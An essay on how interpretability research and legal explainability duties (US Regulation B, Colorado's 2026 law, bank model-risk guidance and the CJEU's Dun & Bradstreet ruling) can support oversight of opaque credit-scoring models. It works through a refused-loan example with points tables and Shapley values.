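# Interpretability Research and Explainability Requirements as Routes to AI Oversight

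## Opaque models and two ways to oversee them

Interpretability research and explainability requirements both respond to the problem that many AI models produce their outputs by calculations nobody can follow. A model is opaque if a person cannot follow its calculation because the calculation is too complex, the model's owner keeps it secret, or both. Interpretability research is a branch of computer science that studies what a trained model computes internally. Explainability requirements are legal rules that require a decision, or the system behind it, to be explainable to someone, such as the person affected or a regulator. Both concern models that influence who gets credit, bail or medical treatment, as well as the large language models behind chatbots and software agents.

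### One loan, refused twice

Some credit-scoring models fit on a single page. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) presents one derived from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The model adds up whole-number points for five facts about a borrower to estimate the chance that they will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. For example, an invented applicant is 40, uses 60% of the limit on her credit cards, has nine open credit lines and no mortgage, and once fell more than a month behind on a payment.

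| Fact | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 | 0 |
| Share of card and other revolving credit in use | +1 per 10%, up to 15 | 6 |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | +1 | 1 |
| At least one real-estate loan | −1 | 0 |
| Any previous delinquency | +9 | 9 |
| Total | | 16 |

A total between 15 and 17 corresponds to a predicted risk of 26.8%. In Chi and Birbil's example, the lender accepts risks up to 10%, which means totals of 9 or less. They suggest further review for anyone above that, but suppose this lender refuses them instead.

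Anyone can work out why. The late payment contributed 9 of the 16 points. Without it, she would have scored 7, with a predicted risk of 2.8%, and got the loan. Paying off her cards would not have been enough, since she would still have had 10 points, but closing two accounts as well would have brought her to 9. She can also dispute the table itself, such as whether one late payment should weigh as much as using 90% of her card limit.

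Suppose the lender replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes the same facts as numbers, multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. It repeats this over several layers until it produces one number, say 27%. The lender can print every weight, but no single weight holds the effect of the late payment. That effect spreads across the first layer, mixes with the other inputs in each later layer, and depends on their values. The lender can rerun the network without the late payment to see whether the answer changes, but it can't read a reason directly from the network as it could from the table.

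The network might still be worth using if it predicted better. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, tested this on about 10,000 home-equity credit applications released by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Their model, which combines ten small scorecards, classified 73.8% of held-out cases correctly. Neural networks of two to eight layers classified between 67.4% and 73.1% correctly, and did best when their inputs were grouped into the same categories the scorecards used. *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification* (2026) reports 72.3% on the same data for a single rule, which compares the applicant's credit score with a cut-off that varies with the size of the loan. That figure is somewhat inflated because it was measured on the same cases used to set the cut-off.

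Cynthia Rudin, one of Chen's co-authors, had already made the general argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). She calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. Credit files are data of this kind, unlike photographs and free text, and Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision.

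### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin uses "black box", the common name for an opaque model, both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that are proprietary. If the lender kept its points table secret, the applicant would know as little about it as about the network. An order to disclose the table would let her understand it, but an order to disclose the network's weights would not help her understand the network. Only complexity is therefore a scientific problem, since secrecy is a matter of law, contracts and commercial interest.

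Even a simple model can confuse people if its formula is secret. FICO publishes the broad weights of its score (35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, and so on) but not the formula. Chen and colleagues describe notices that list a customer's low credit use as a strength and having fewer than five accounts as a sign of risk. With the formula, the customer could work out whether to borrow more or less.

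Companies defend secrecy partly by arguing that people would game a published score. Rudin replies that a score people can game was probably badly designed, since raising one's credit score should mean becoming a better borrower. The invented applicant's case suggests that both sides have a point. Once she has paid off her cards, closing two accounts takes her from refusal to acceptance, though it does not obviously make her a safer customer.

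The firm making the decision often does not fully understand the AI either. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites a survey by British financial regulators in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because outside suppliers had provided it.

### Interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and interpretability research

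An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a trained person to follow its whole calculation. The points table, a short decision tree and Chen's ten scorecards qualify, though following all 23 of the scorecards' inputs takes some effort.

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for an opaque model's output after the model has produced it. One common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used attribution method, slightly alters an applicant's data, reruns the model on the altered versions, and fits a simple model to the results. Another form is the counterfactual explanation, which states how the inputs would have had to differ to change the decision, such as "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt." Methods that only need to query a model work on almost any model, including one whose owner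 won't disclose its internals.

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal computation. They record its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), look for patterns that match recognisable concepts, and alter those patterns to see whether the output changes. Researchers in the sub-field of mechanistic interpretability look for the mechanisms behind a behaviour, using tools such as sparse autoencoders, which split activations into components that people can try to label. For the refused loan, a post-hoc method might show that the late payment mattered a great deal, while interpretability researchers would try to establish how the network used that information.

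Any such account may be wrong, even if it sounds plausible. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model's output. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations can never be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every respect would be the model, making the original unnecessary. This seems right for explanations of a whole model. The argument is weaker for a single counterfactual, which anyone with access to the model can check by rerunning it, though a counterfactual leaves out nearly everything else about the calculation.

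Rudin also points out that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe the model. For example, a simple rule based on applicants' neighbourhoods might predict most of the network's refusals because neighbourhood correlates with debt, even if the lender never gave the network an address. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that small changes to the input can produce drastically different explanations, and that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

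### Unsettled words

Lawyers and computer scientists use "explainable" and "interpretable" inconsistently, both across and within the two professions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that policy discussions mostly use "explainability", while academic papers mostly use "interpretability". They use explainability for why a model gave an output and interpretability for how its inner workings produced it, and note that the American standards agency NIST reverses these definitions. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, uses "interpretability" to mean how understandable and helpful an output is to its intended user, which has little to do with the model's inner workings.

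Researchers disagree about whether even a simple linear formula is explainable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider any inherently interpretable model explainable as well. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, call a linear formula interpretable but not explainable until some method turns its weights into an account that a layperson can use. Seven of 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) treated the two words as interchangeable, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent. A rule requiring only that systems be "explainable" could therefore mean a published scorecard, an attribution method added to a network, or a clearly written letter.

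### Three strengths of requirement

The mildest explainability requirement is a duty to give reasons for a decision. An American who is refused a mortgage is entitled to the specific reasons, which lenders commonly give as standard phrases called reason codes. Debevoise explains that the applicant is not entitled to every factor and its weight. A lender could keep the neural network and use a post-hoc method to draw up the list of reasons.

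A duty of design requires a system's maker to build it so that the people who work with it can understand its outputs and use them properly. The European Union's AI Act imposes such a duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Under this duty, the loan officer would need some way of judging when to trust the network's 27%.

The strictest requirement is a deployment limit that bars anyone from using a system they cannot explain for a given kind of decision. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has a similar rule for models that banks buy from outside. A bank must not consider such a model fit for purpose if it does not fully understand it. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, Rudin suggests making companies report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

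Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry about the downsides of strict rules. They would let banks use complex models that perform better if safeguards are in place, but would keep tighter restrictions on models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. The disagreement depends largely on whether an equally good interpretable model exists. One does for the FICO data, so Rudin's rule would exclude the network without losing accuracy. Where the opaque model is better, Rudin's rule does not apply, and only an unconditional limit on opaque models would force a choice between accuracy and scrutiny.

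Policy documents have seldom been this specific. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed government communications, reports, regulations and standards from the EU, the US and the UK since 2018, and compared them with the research literature. It found no agreed definitions, and the documents often mentioned explainability without specifying who should receive an explanation or for what purpose. Successive drafts of the EU's AI Act shifted from explanations for end users towards traceability and oversight. The US funded the first research programme on explainable AI, announced in 2016, but relied mostly on industry to regulate itself. British regulators published detailed but non-binding guidance.

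Nannini and colleagues also noted that the documents left much to providers' discretion, and warned that a provider with little interest in the matter would choose the easiest way to comply. Their survey is now partly out of date, since the AI Act was still a draft at the time, but guidance has remained vague in at least one field, finance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues examined six sets of guidance on model risk from financial authorities in five countries and found that only a couple explicitly mentioned explainability.

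### Four audiences

The refused applicant wants to know whether the lender had her facts right, what she could change, and whether she has grounds to contest the decision before the lender, a regulator or a court. The loan officer, who uses the model, needs to know when to override its score, for example because the model has no information about the applicant's new job. A regulator needs to see how the model behaves across all applicants, including whether it discriminates unlawfully. The developer needs enough detail to find and fix faults.

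These needs call for different methods. A local explanation, which covers a single output, suits the applicant. Developers and regulators are more interested in global explanations, which describe a model's overall behaviour. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) says that most existing methods were designed for developers. Using credit scoring as its example, it argues that technical details alone do not give an applicant knowledge she can act on. It also mentions tax lawyers who found technically generated explanations completely unlike anything they normally worked with.

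Debevoise makes a different objection, that people ask more of machines than of each other. A loan officer does not know exactly how much her view of the economy influenced a refusal, and the law requires only her main reasons. That standard is reasonable for the letter to the applicant but less convincing for the regulator, because one officer's quirks affect only the files she handles, while a fault in a model can affect every application the lender receives.

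### Detecting a problem and acting on it

Oversight is the ability to detect a problem and act on it. An explanation helps with detection but does not by itself enable anyone to act. Gyevnar and colleagues see a basic difference between law and research on explainable AI: the law treats transparency as a means to ends such as accountability, while the research tends to treat it as an end in itself.

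Suppose the late payment on the applicant's file belongs to someone else with a similar name. She can see from the points table that she was denied the loan because of this one entry. But knowing this won't get her the loan unless the lender must correct the record and score her again. A right to a new decision would also be useless to her if she never learned that the late payment counted.

Every case of this kind therefore raises two questions. What did the research or the rule achieve? If it failed, was the cause a lack of knowledge, or a problem with rules, access or incentives? If the network rejects her application and no available method can establish why, knowledge is missing. If the lender hides a points table, she lacks access. If the lender knows the true reason and sends a vague letter, the rules were too weak or the lender had too little incentive to follow them. Rudin describes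 such an incentive problem among companies that sell secret models, which profit from the secrecy and complexity while someone else is harmed when a mistyped entry produces the wrong score. Better interpretability methods would help with the unexplained network, but they would not give her access to the hidden table or make the letter more specific.

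## Refused credit in the United States: a duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion or age, and in 1976 Congress added a duty to tell refused applicants why they were refused. The duty also covers closed accounts, worsened terms and refusals to raise a credit limit. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now maintains.

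The CFPB (2022), in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, gave two main purposes for the duty, citing a Senate report and later court rulings. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reason can improve their position or correct a mistake. The same reason may not serve both purposes. A letter has to name whatever the lender really relied on if it is to expose discrimination, but the applicant may be unable to change or check that.

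### What the letter must contain

*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes Regulation B's requirement that lenders either state their reasons in the refusal letter or tell the applicant that she may ask for them within 60 days. Either way, the reasons must be specific. A lender can't simply write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards.

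Under the official commentary on this part of the regulation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. If a model passed the applicant and a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but the bureau thinks a list of more than four is unlikely to help.

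The lender does not have to tell the applicant how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. It also does not have to tell her what would have changed the decision.

### Reading reasons off a points table

The invented applicant got 9 of her 16 points for her late payment and 6 for her card use. Choosing reasons by raw points can mislead, because most people get some points for using their cards. The commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons. The lender can compare her score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and list the factors on which she did worst by comparison.

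The averages below are invented. More points mean more risk.

| Fact | This applicant | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | 0 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Share of revolving credit in use | 6 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| At least one real-estate loan | 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Any previous delinquency | 9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

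The late payment is the first reason under either comparison, at about 7 points worse than average. If the lender compares her with all applicants, card use comes second, at 2.8 points worse. If the lender compares her with people who only just pass, who mostly have heavily used cards and no late payments, she does slightly better than average on card use, so it is no longer a reason and her lack of a mortgage comes second. Either letter complies with Regulation B. There can be more than one correct answer to what the principal reasons were, even when anyone can follow the whole calculation.

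Both comparisons need a separate score for each factor. A lender with a points table can work out the averages once, while building the model, and then have a computer write every letter. A neural network has no such scores, so the duty gave lenders a practical reason to stay with scorecards and other simple models, as they did for decades. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (November 2026) that lenders have only recently moved to more complex machine learning.

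### The bureau's circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB stated in its 2022 circular that the duty applied equally to every credit decision, whatever the technology. A lender could not use a complex algorithm if it could not then give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own model was no defence. On this reading, the duty also limited which models lenders could deploy. In a note, the bureau warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate the model, and that lenders who use them must be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

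A second circular, CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), dealt with vague reasons. Lenders can take reasons from a checklist on the bureau's sample forms, but the bureau warned them not to tick the closest item if it was inaccurate. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, it would probably have to name the type of shop or goods instead of writing "purchasing history". The bureau was concerned that complex models may use data that people don't expect a lender to have.

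These circulars explained how the bureau interpreted existing law and did not bind lenders. In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew both, along with 65 other guidance documents. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gave the same reasons for all 67. The bureau would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require. The bureau raised no specific objection to either circular and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

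The duty remains. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal affected neither the Act nor the official commentary, and the commentary already requires accurate reasons that the lender actually used. A lender whose model yields no such reasons still cannot send a lawful letter, but it is now less likely to be caught. Other federal regulators and state attorneys general can enforce the law, and applicants can sue, but an applicant who receives a plausible letter has little way of knowing that it is wrong.

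In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule amending Regulation B, effective 21 July. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule didn't change the duty to give reasons, but the letters telling applicants why they were refused are a poor substitute for the test. A letter might reveal that a lender refused one person on a forbidden ground, but it takes data on many applicants to find out that a model refuses one group twice as often as another.

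### Colorado's notice

Colorado will soon require its own notice. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect; LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the change to 14 May 2026. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, and that date had not changed when Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reviewed the law in *A view from DC* in late November.

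The 2024 law would have required companies to state their principal reasons. The new one requires them to describe the decision and the tool's role in it, in plain language, within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The consumer can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used, though the company may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. She can also have incorrect data corrected and, where "commercially reasonable", have a person reconsider the decision. This reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the principal factors behind the tool's output, but the statute gives the consumer no right to know those factors. Outside lending, where no federal law requires reasons, a company could apparently comply by telling her that a scoring tool had recommended refusal.

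The two laws complement each other for a refused borrower. If the late payment on her file belongs to someone else, Regulation B entitles her to learn that it counted against her, and Colorado's law should let her have the error corrected and the decision reconsidered. Lenders can combine the notices in one letter if it meets both laws' requirements.

Enforcement looks weak. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature budgeted for an extra four-tenths of a full-time post. The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January, but these were still an interim draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another 12 months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The attorney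 general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which Crenshaw considered too vague for businesses to plan around. This offer suggests that a company is unlikely to face enforcement early on merely for sending a consumer an uninformative letter.

### Shapley values

A lender that uses a neural network needs another way to get a score for each factor. One popular method is the Shapley value, a form of feature attribution. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. In credit, the players are the facts about the applicant, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and that of a reference applicant, usually someone the lender would accept.

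The calculation starts from the reference applicant's file and switches the facts, one at a time, to the refused applicant's values. Each switch moves the score by some amount, which may depend on the facts already switched. The Shapley value of a fact is the average amount by which it moves the score, taken over every possible order of switching. As a formula, the value of fact *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

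*N* is the set of all *n* facts, and *S* is any group of them without *i*. *v*(*S*) is the change in the score when the facts in *S* take the refused applicant's values and all others keep the reference values. The square bracket gives the effect of adding *i* to *S*, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the facts in which those in *S*, and no others, come before *i*.

For example, a model in which higher scores are better might subtract 20 points for high debt, 30 for a short credit history, and a further 60 if high debt and low income occur together. Low income alone would not change the score. An applicant with high debt, a short credit history and low income would lose 110 points.

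A short history lowers the score by 30 points in every order, so its Shapley value is 30. Low income lowers the score by 60 points if high debt is already in the file and has no effect if it isn't. Debt comes before income in half of the orders, so the average for income is 30. High debt lowers the score by 20 points if it comes before low income and by 80 if it comes after, for an average of 50. The three values add up to the full 110-point drop.

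The lender could measure the effect of the same faults in simpler ways. It could add each fault alone to a clean file and see how far the score falls, or remove each fault alone from the real file and see how far the score rises. The second method is a simple kind of counterfactual explanation.

| Fault | Shapley value | Added alone to a clean file | Removed alone from the real file |
|---|---|---|---|
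| High debt | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Low income | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Short history | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 110 | 50 | 170 |

All three methods describe the same model correctly, but their results differ. When the lender adds faults to a clean file, a short history ranks first and low income is irrelevant. When it removes faults from the real file, low income ranks second and a short history ranks last. Only the Shapley values add up to the points the applicant lost, because adding faults misses the 60-point joint penalty and removing them counts it twice.

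The choice could matter a great deal to her. Suppose a clean file scores 700, the pass mark is 640, and she scores 590. She would get the loan without the high debt, which would raise her score to 670, or without the low income, which would raise it to 650. A longer history would raise it only to 620. If the lender tested how much each fault alone lowered a clean file's score and reported only the fault with the largest effect, it would name her short history, even though fixing that alone would not get her the loan.

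### When faithful explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists and found that most had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. The data scientists often resolved them informally, for example by choosing a favourite method.

Testing which explanation is most faithful may not settle the choice, because the tests can conflict too. One common test, comprehensiveness, removes the facts that an explanation names and measures how much the model's support for its decision drops. Another, sufficiency, keeps only those facts and measures how much support remains. In the loan above, a letter that names only high debt does better on comprehensiveness, since removing the debt restores 80 points and removing the short history restores only 30. A letter that names only the short history does better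 on sufficiency, since the short history alone takes away 30 points and high debt alone takes away only 20. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third test, which checks how well an explanation's scores predict changes in the model's output.

They then rewrite eight published tests in a common form. Each test specifies which altered inputs to compare with the real one, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. In their view, the tests share one idea of accuracy but differ on what the explanation claims. A list of reasons could mean that the refusal depended on these facts, or that these facts were enough to cause it. Somebody has to choose between these meanings based on what the explanation is for, because better measurement won't show which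 is right.

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a procedure for writing refusal letters. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, proposed the procedure, and the bank later sought to patent it. It groups related inputs into factors, calculates each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved reference applicant, and reports the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone who barely qualified, because the letter is supposed to show where the applicant fell short. The procedure allows this, but the bank's researchers illustrated it with a stronger profile, set at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. The argument is based more on the law's purpose than on its text, since the official commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants.

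Choosing which reasons to give is harder when factors affect a score jointly. In one example, a short credit history and high card use add 4 to a risk score, but only when they occur together. A delinquency independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the joint factors, so a letter with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the card-use figure was a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

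The lender could instead rank factors by the effect of removing each one alone, but this can miss important factors. Some models apply a penalty if either of two faults is present. If an applicant has both, removing one changes nothing, so both faults score zero even though they caused the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement. The Shapley method makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, but Regulation B does not define the phrase that way, or in any other way that would settle which method to use.

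It is unclear how much this affects real applicants. Shanklin and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not measure how often lenders' models contain joint effects large enough to change the reasons in a letter. If a model only adds up points, all three methods in the loan example give the same results when they use the same reference applicant.

When the methods differ, the lender can choose whichever defensible explanation suits it best. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this makes such explanations unsuitable when the parties giving and receiving them have opposing interests. The results depend on the method, its settings and the reference data, and there is usually no agreed truth to check them against. For example, a lender that knows its income data is unreliable could choose the method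 of adding each fault to a clean file, find that low income contributes nothing, and leave it out of the letter. The applicant, who can't query the model, would not learn that other methods rank income second. A dishonest lender could also falsify its explanations.

Bordt and colleagues' argument is convincing as long as lenders may choose freely how to explain a refusal, but the law could restrict that choice. The model in the loan example is fully known, so its conflicting explanations don't come from a lack of scientific knowledge. A regulator could prescribe one method and one kind of reference applicant, or make each lender commit to a method before seeing any results. The letter would still be a partial account, but the lender could no longer compare methods and pick the one with the most convenient result. Regulation B instead allows any method whose results are substantially similar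 to those of either comparison in its commentary, and the points table shows that even those two can disagree. Requiring interpretable models would remove the need for approximations but, because of such disagreements, would not settle which reasons belong in the letter.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors are more concerned with whether a bank can rely on the model across thousands of loans and in a recession unlike anything in the model's data. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from wrong or misused models. They told banks to check that a model's design and assumptions made sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. Banks also had to have the model challenged by competent people who had not built it and who had enough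 influence to get it changed. The same requirements applied to models that banks bought.

In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with revised guidance. It keeps the basic checks but puts more emphasis on fitting them to the size of the bank and the importance of the model. It excludes generative AI but covers the kind of neural network that scores loans.

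The list of reasons in a refusal letter would be of little use for these checks. In the loan example, the Shapley values were 50 for debt, 30 for income and 30 for history. A simpler model that subtracted 50, 30 and 30 points for the same faults would produce the same list for this applicant. But someone with a low income and no other fault would lose 30 points under the simpler model and none under the real one. A bank's reviewers could discover the joint penalty by changing several facts at once, and then ask whether past defaults justify it.

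Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, addresses AI more directly in its rules. Its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, explicitly covers AI and machine learning, and applies to insurers and trust companies as well as banks. Under the guideline, institutions should keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one, and match the level of scrutiny to the rating. The rating takes into account the model's complexity, autonomy and effect on customers. An opaque credit model would therefore tend to face closer scrutiny, but not an automatic ban.

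None of this tells a refused applicant why she was refused. Supervisors generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential, and even a model that passes every check will score her wrongly if her file contains someone else's late payment. Accurate refusal letters, in turn, do not show that a model is sound, since a bank can correctly report what its model relied on even if that model will fail in the next recession. However, the duty to give reasons applies to all creditors, including finance companies and online lenders that no bank supervisor examines.

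## CK v Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria: the European right to an explanation

In the European Union, a refused applicant's right to reasons comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to see the personal data a company holds about them and gives them further rights when a computer makes an important decision about them without human involvement. These rights apply well beyond lending, and the leading judgment on them from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, arose from a phone contract worth €10 a month.

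### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a woman known as CK. It relied on an automated assessment that rated her as not creditworthy enough, made by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells credit assessments.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. By the time it went to court, D&B had told CK a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It argued that the rest of the information was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B's disclosures did not enable CK to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

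That ruling was final, but D&B gave her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, so CK sued again. Vienna's Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what D&B had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data that D&B had used, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. If that list was enough to reconstruct the score, D&B's model probably resembled the one-page points table for loans described earlier, and CK's difficulty would have been the model's secrecy rather than its complexity.

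The expert also wanted D&B to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check its account. According to the information D&B had given CK, her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her for poor credit. The Vienna court saw clear signs that D&B's account was untrue. In February 2022 it asked the CJEU what Article 15(1)(h) required, and whether CK was entitled to enough information to verify what D&B told her.

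### When a score counts as the decision

The CJEU put CK's case on hold while it dealt with an earlier one about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Article 15(1)(h) applies to automated decisions, and a credit agency can argue that it decides nothing because it only supplies a number. According to CJEU (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its business partners made the decisions.

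Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU held that it applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automatic, and its effect was significant because the German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. A score therefore counts as a decision in itself if the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

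The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it lacked the information.

Under Article 22, the GDPR also prohibits automated decisions of this kind unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let her give her side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. That court had serious doubts, partly because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

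One weakness of this test is that an applicant's rights against the agency depend on how someone else uses the score. If her bank nearly always follows it, the agency has made an automated decision about her. But if the bank weighs it against several other factors, the agency may owe her no explanation, even though it calculated the score in the same way.

### What the company must explain

Legal scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The word appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes the debate and notes that France and Hungary had put an explicit right into their national laws. In CK's case the CJEU settled the main point, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated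 decision worked and of its result. The Court reasoned from the provision's purpose, since people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to understand how the company used the data.

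A company does not meet this standard by handing over a complex formula or algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A lender that uses a neural network therefore could not comply by disclosing the weights. A company also cannot refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar position in a 2022 circular that it later withdrew, but the CJEU's interpretation binds courts throughout the EU.

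The Court objected to the "mere communication" of a complex formula, but some formulas may still need to be disclosed. For example, a short points table with the applicant's own points filled in might well be the clearest explanation available.

The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the suggestion gives companies a reason to use one.

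Another part of Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which lets them check it for errors. A European applicant can ask for her whole file and have any error corrected, such as someone else's late payment, whether or not it affected her score. An American refusal letter would reveal that late payment only if it was a principal reason for the refusal.

The Court told the Vienna judges that if they confirmed the contradiction in D&B's account, and D&B had withheld the profile it made for the phone operator, CK was entitled to see that profile. D&B would also have to explain why that profile differed from the favourable result it had given her. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list or say that CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself.

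### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, if it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Colorado's new law, by contrast, leaves that judgment to the company.

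This procedure partly makes up for the applicant's inability to check the explanation. A company can easily give a short, readable account that is false, and the formula needed to detect this is hard to read and may be secret. A judge can privately compare the formula and other people's scores with what the company told the applicant. This works only if the case reaches a judge who has expert help, as the Vienna court did.

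The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won a final judgment in Austria, and sent the dispute back to Vienna for a decision. Hardly anyone would go to this trouble over a phone contract. D&B already had a legal duty to explain, and the expert easily identified what information was needed. CK lacked a way to enforce that duty, and better interpretability methods would not have provided one.

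### Overlapping European rights

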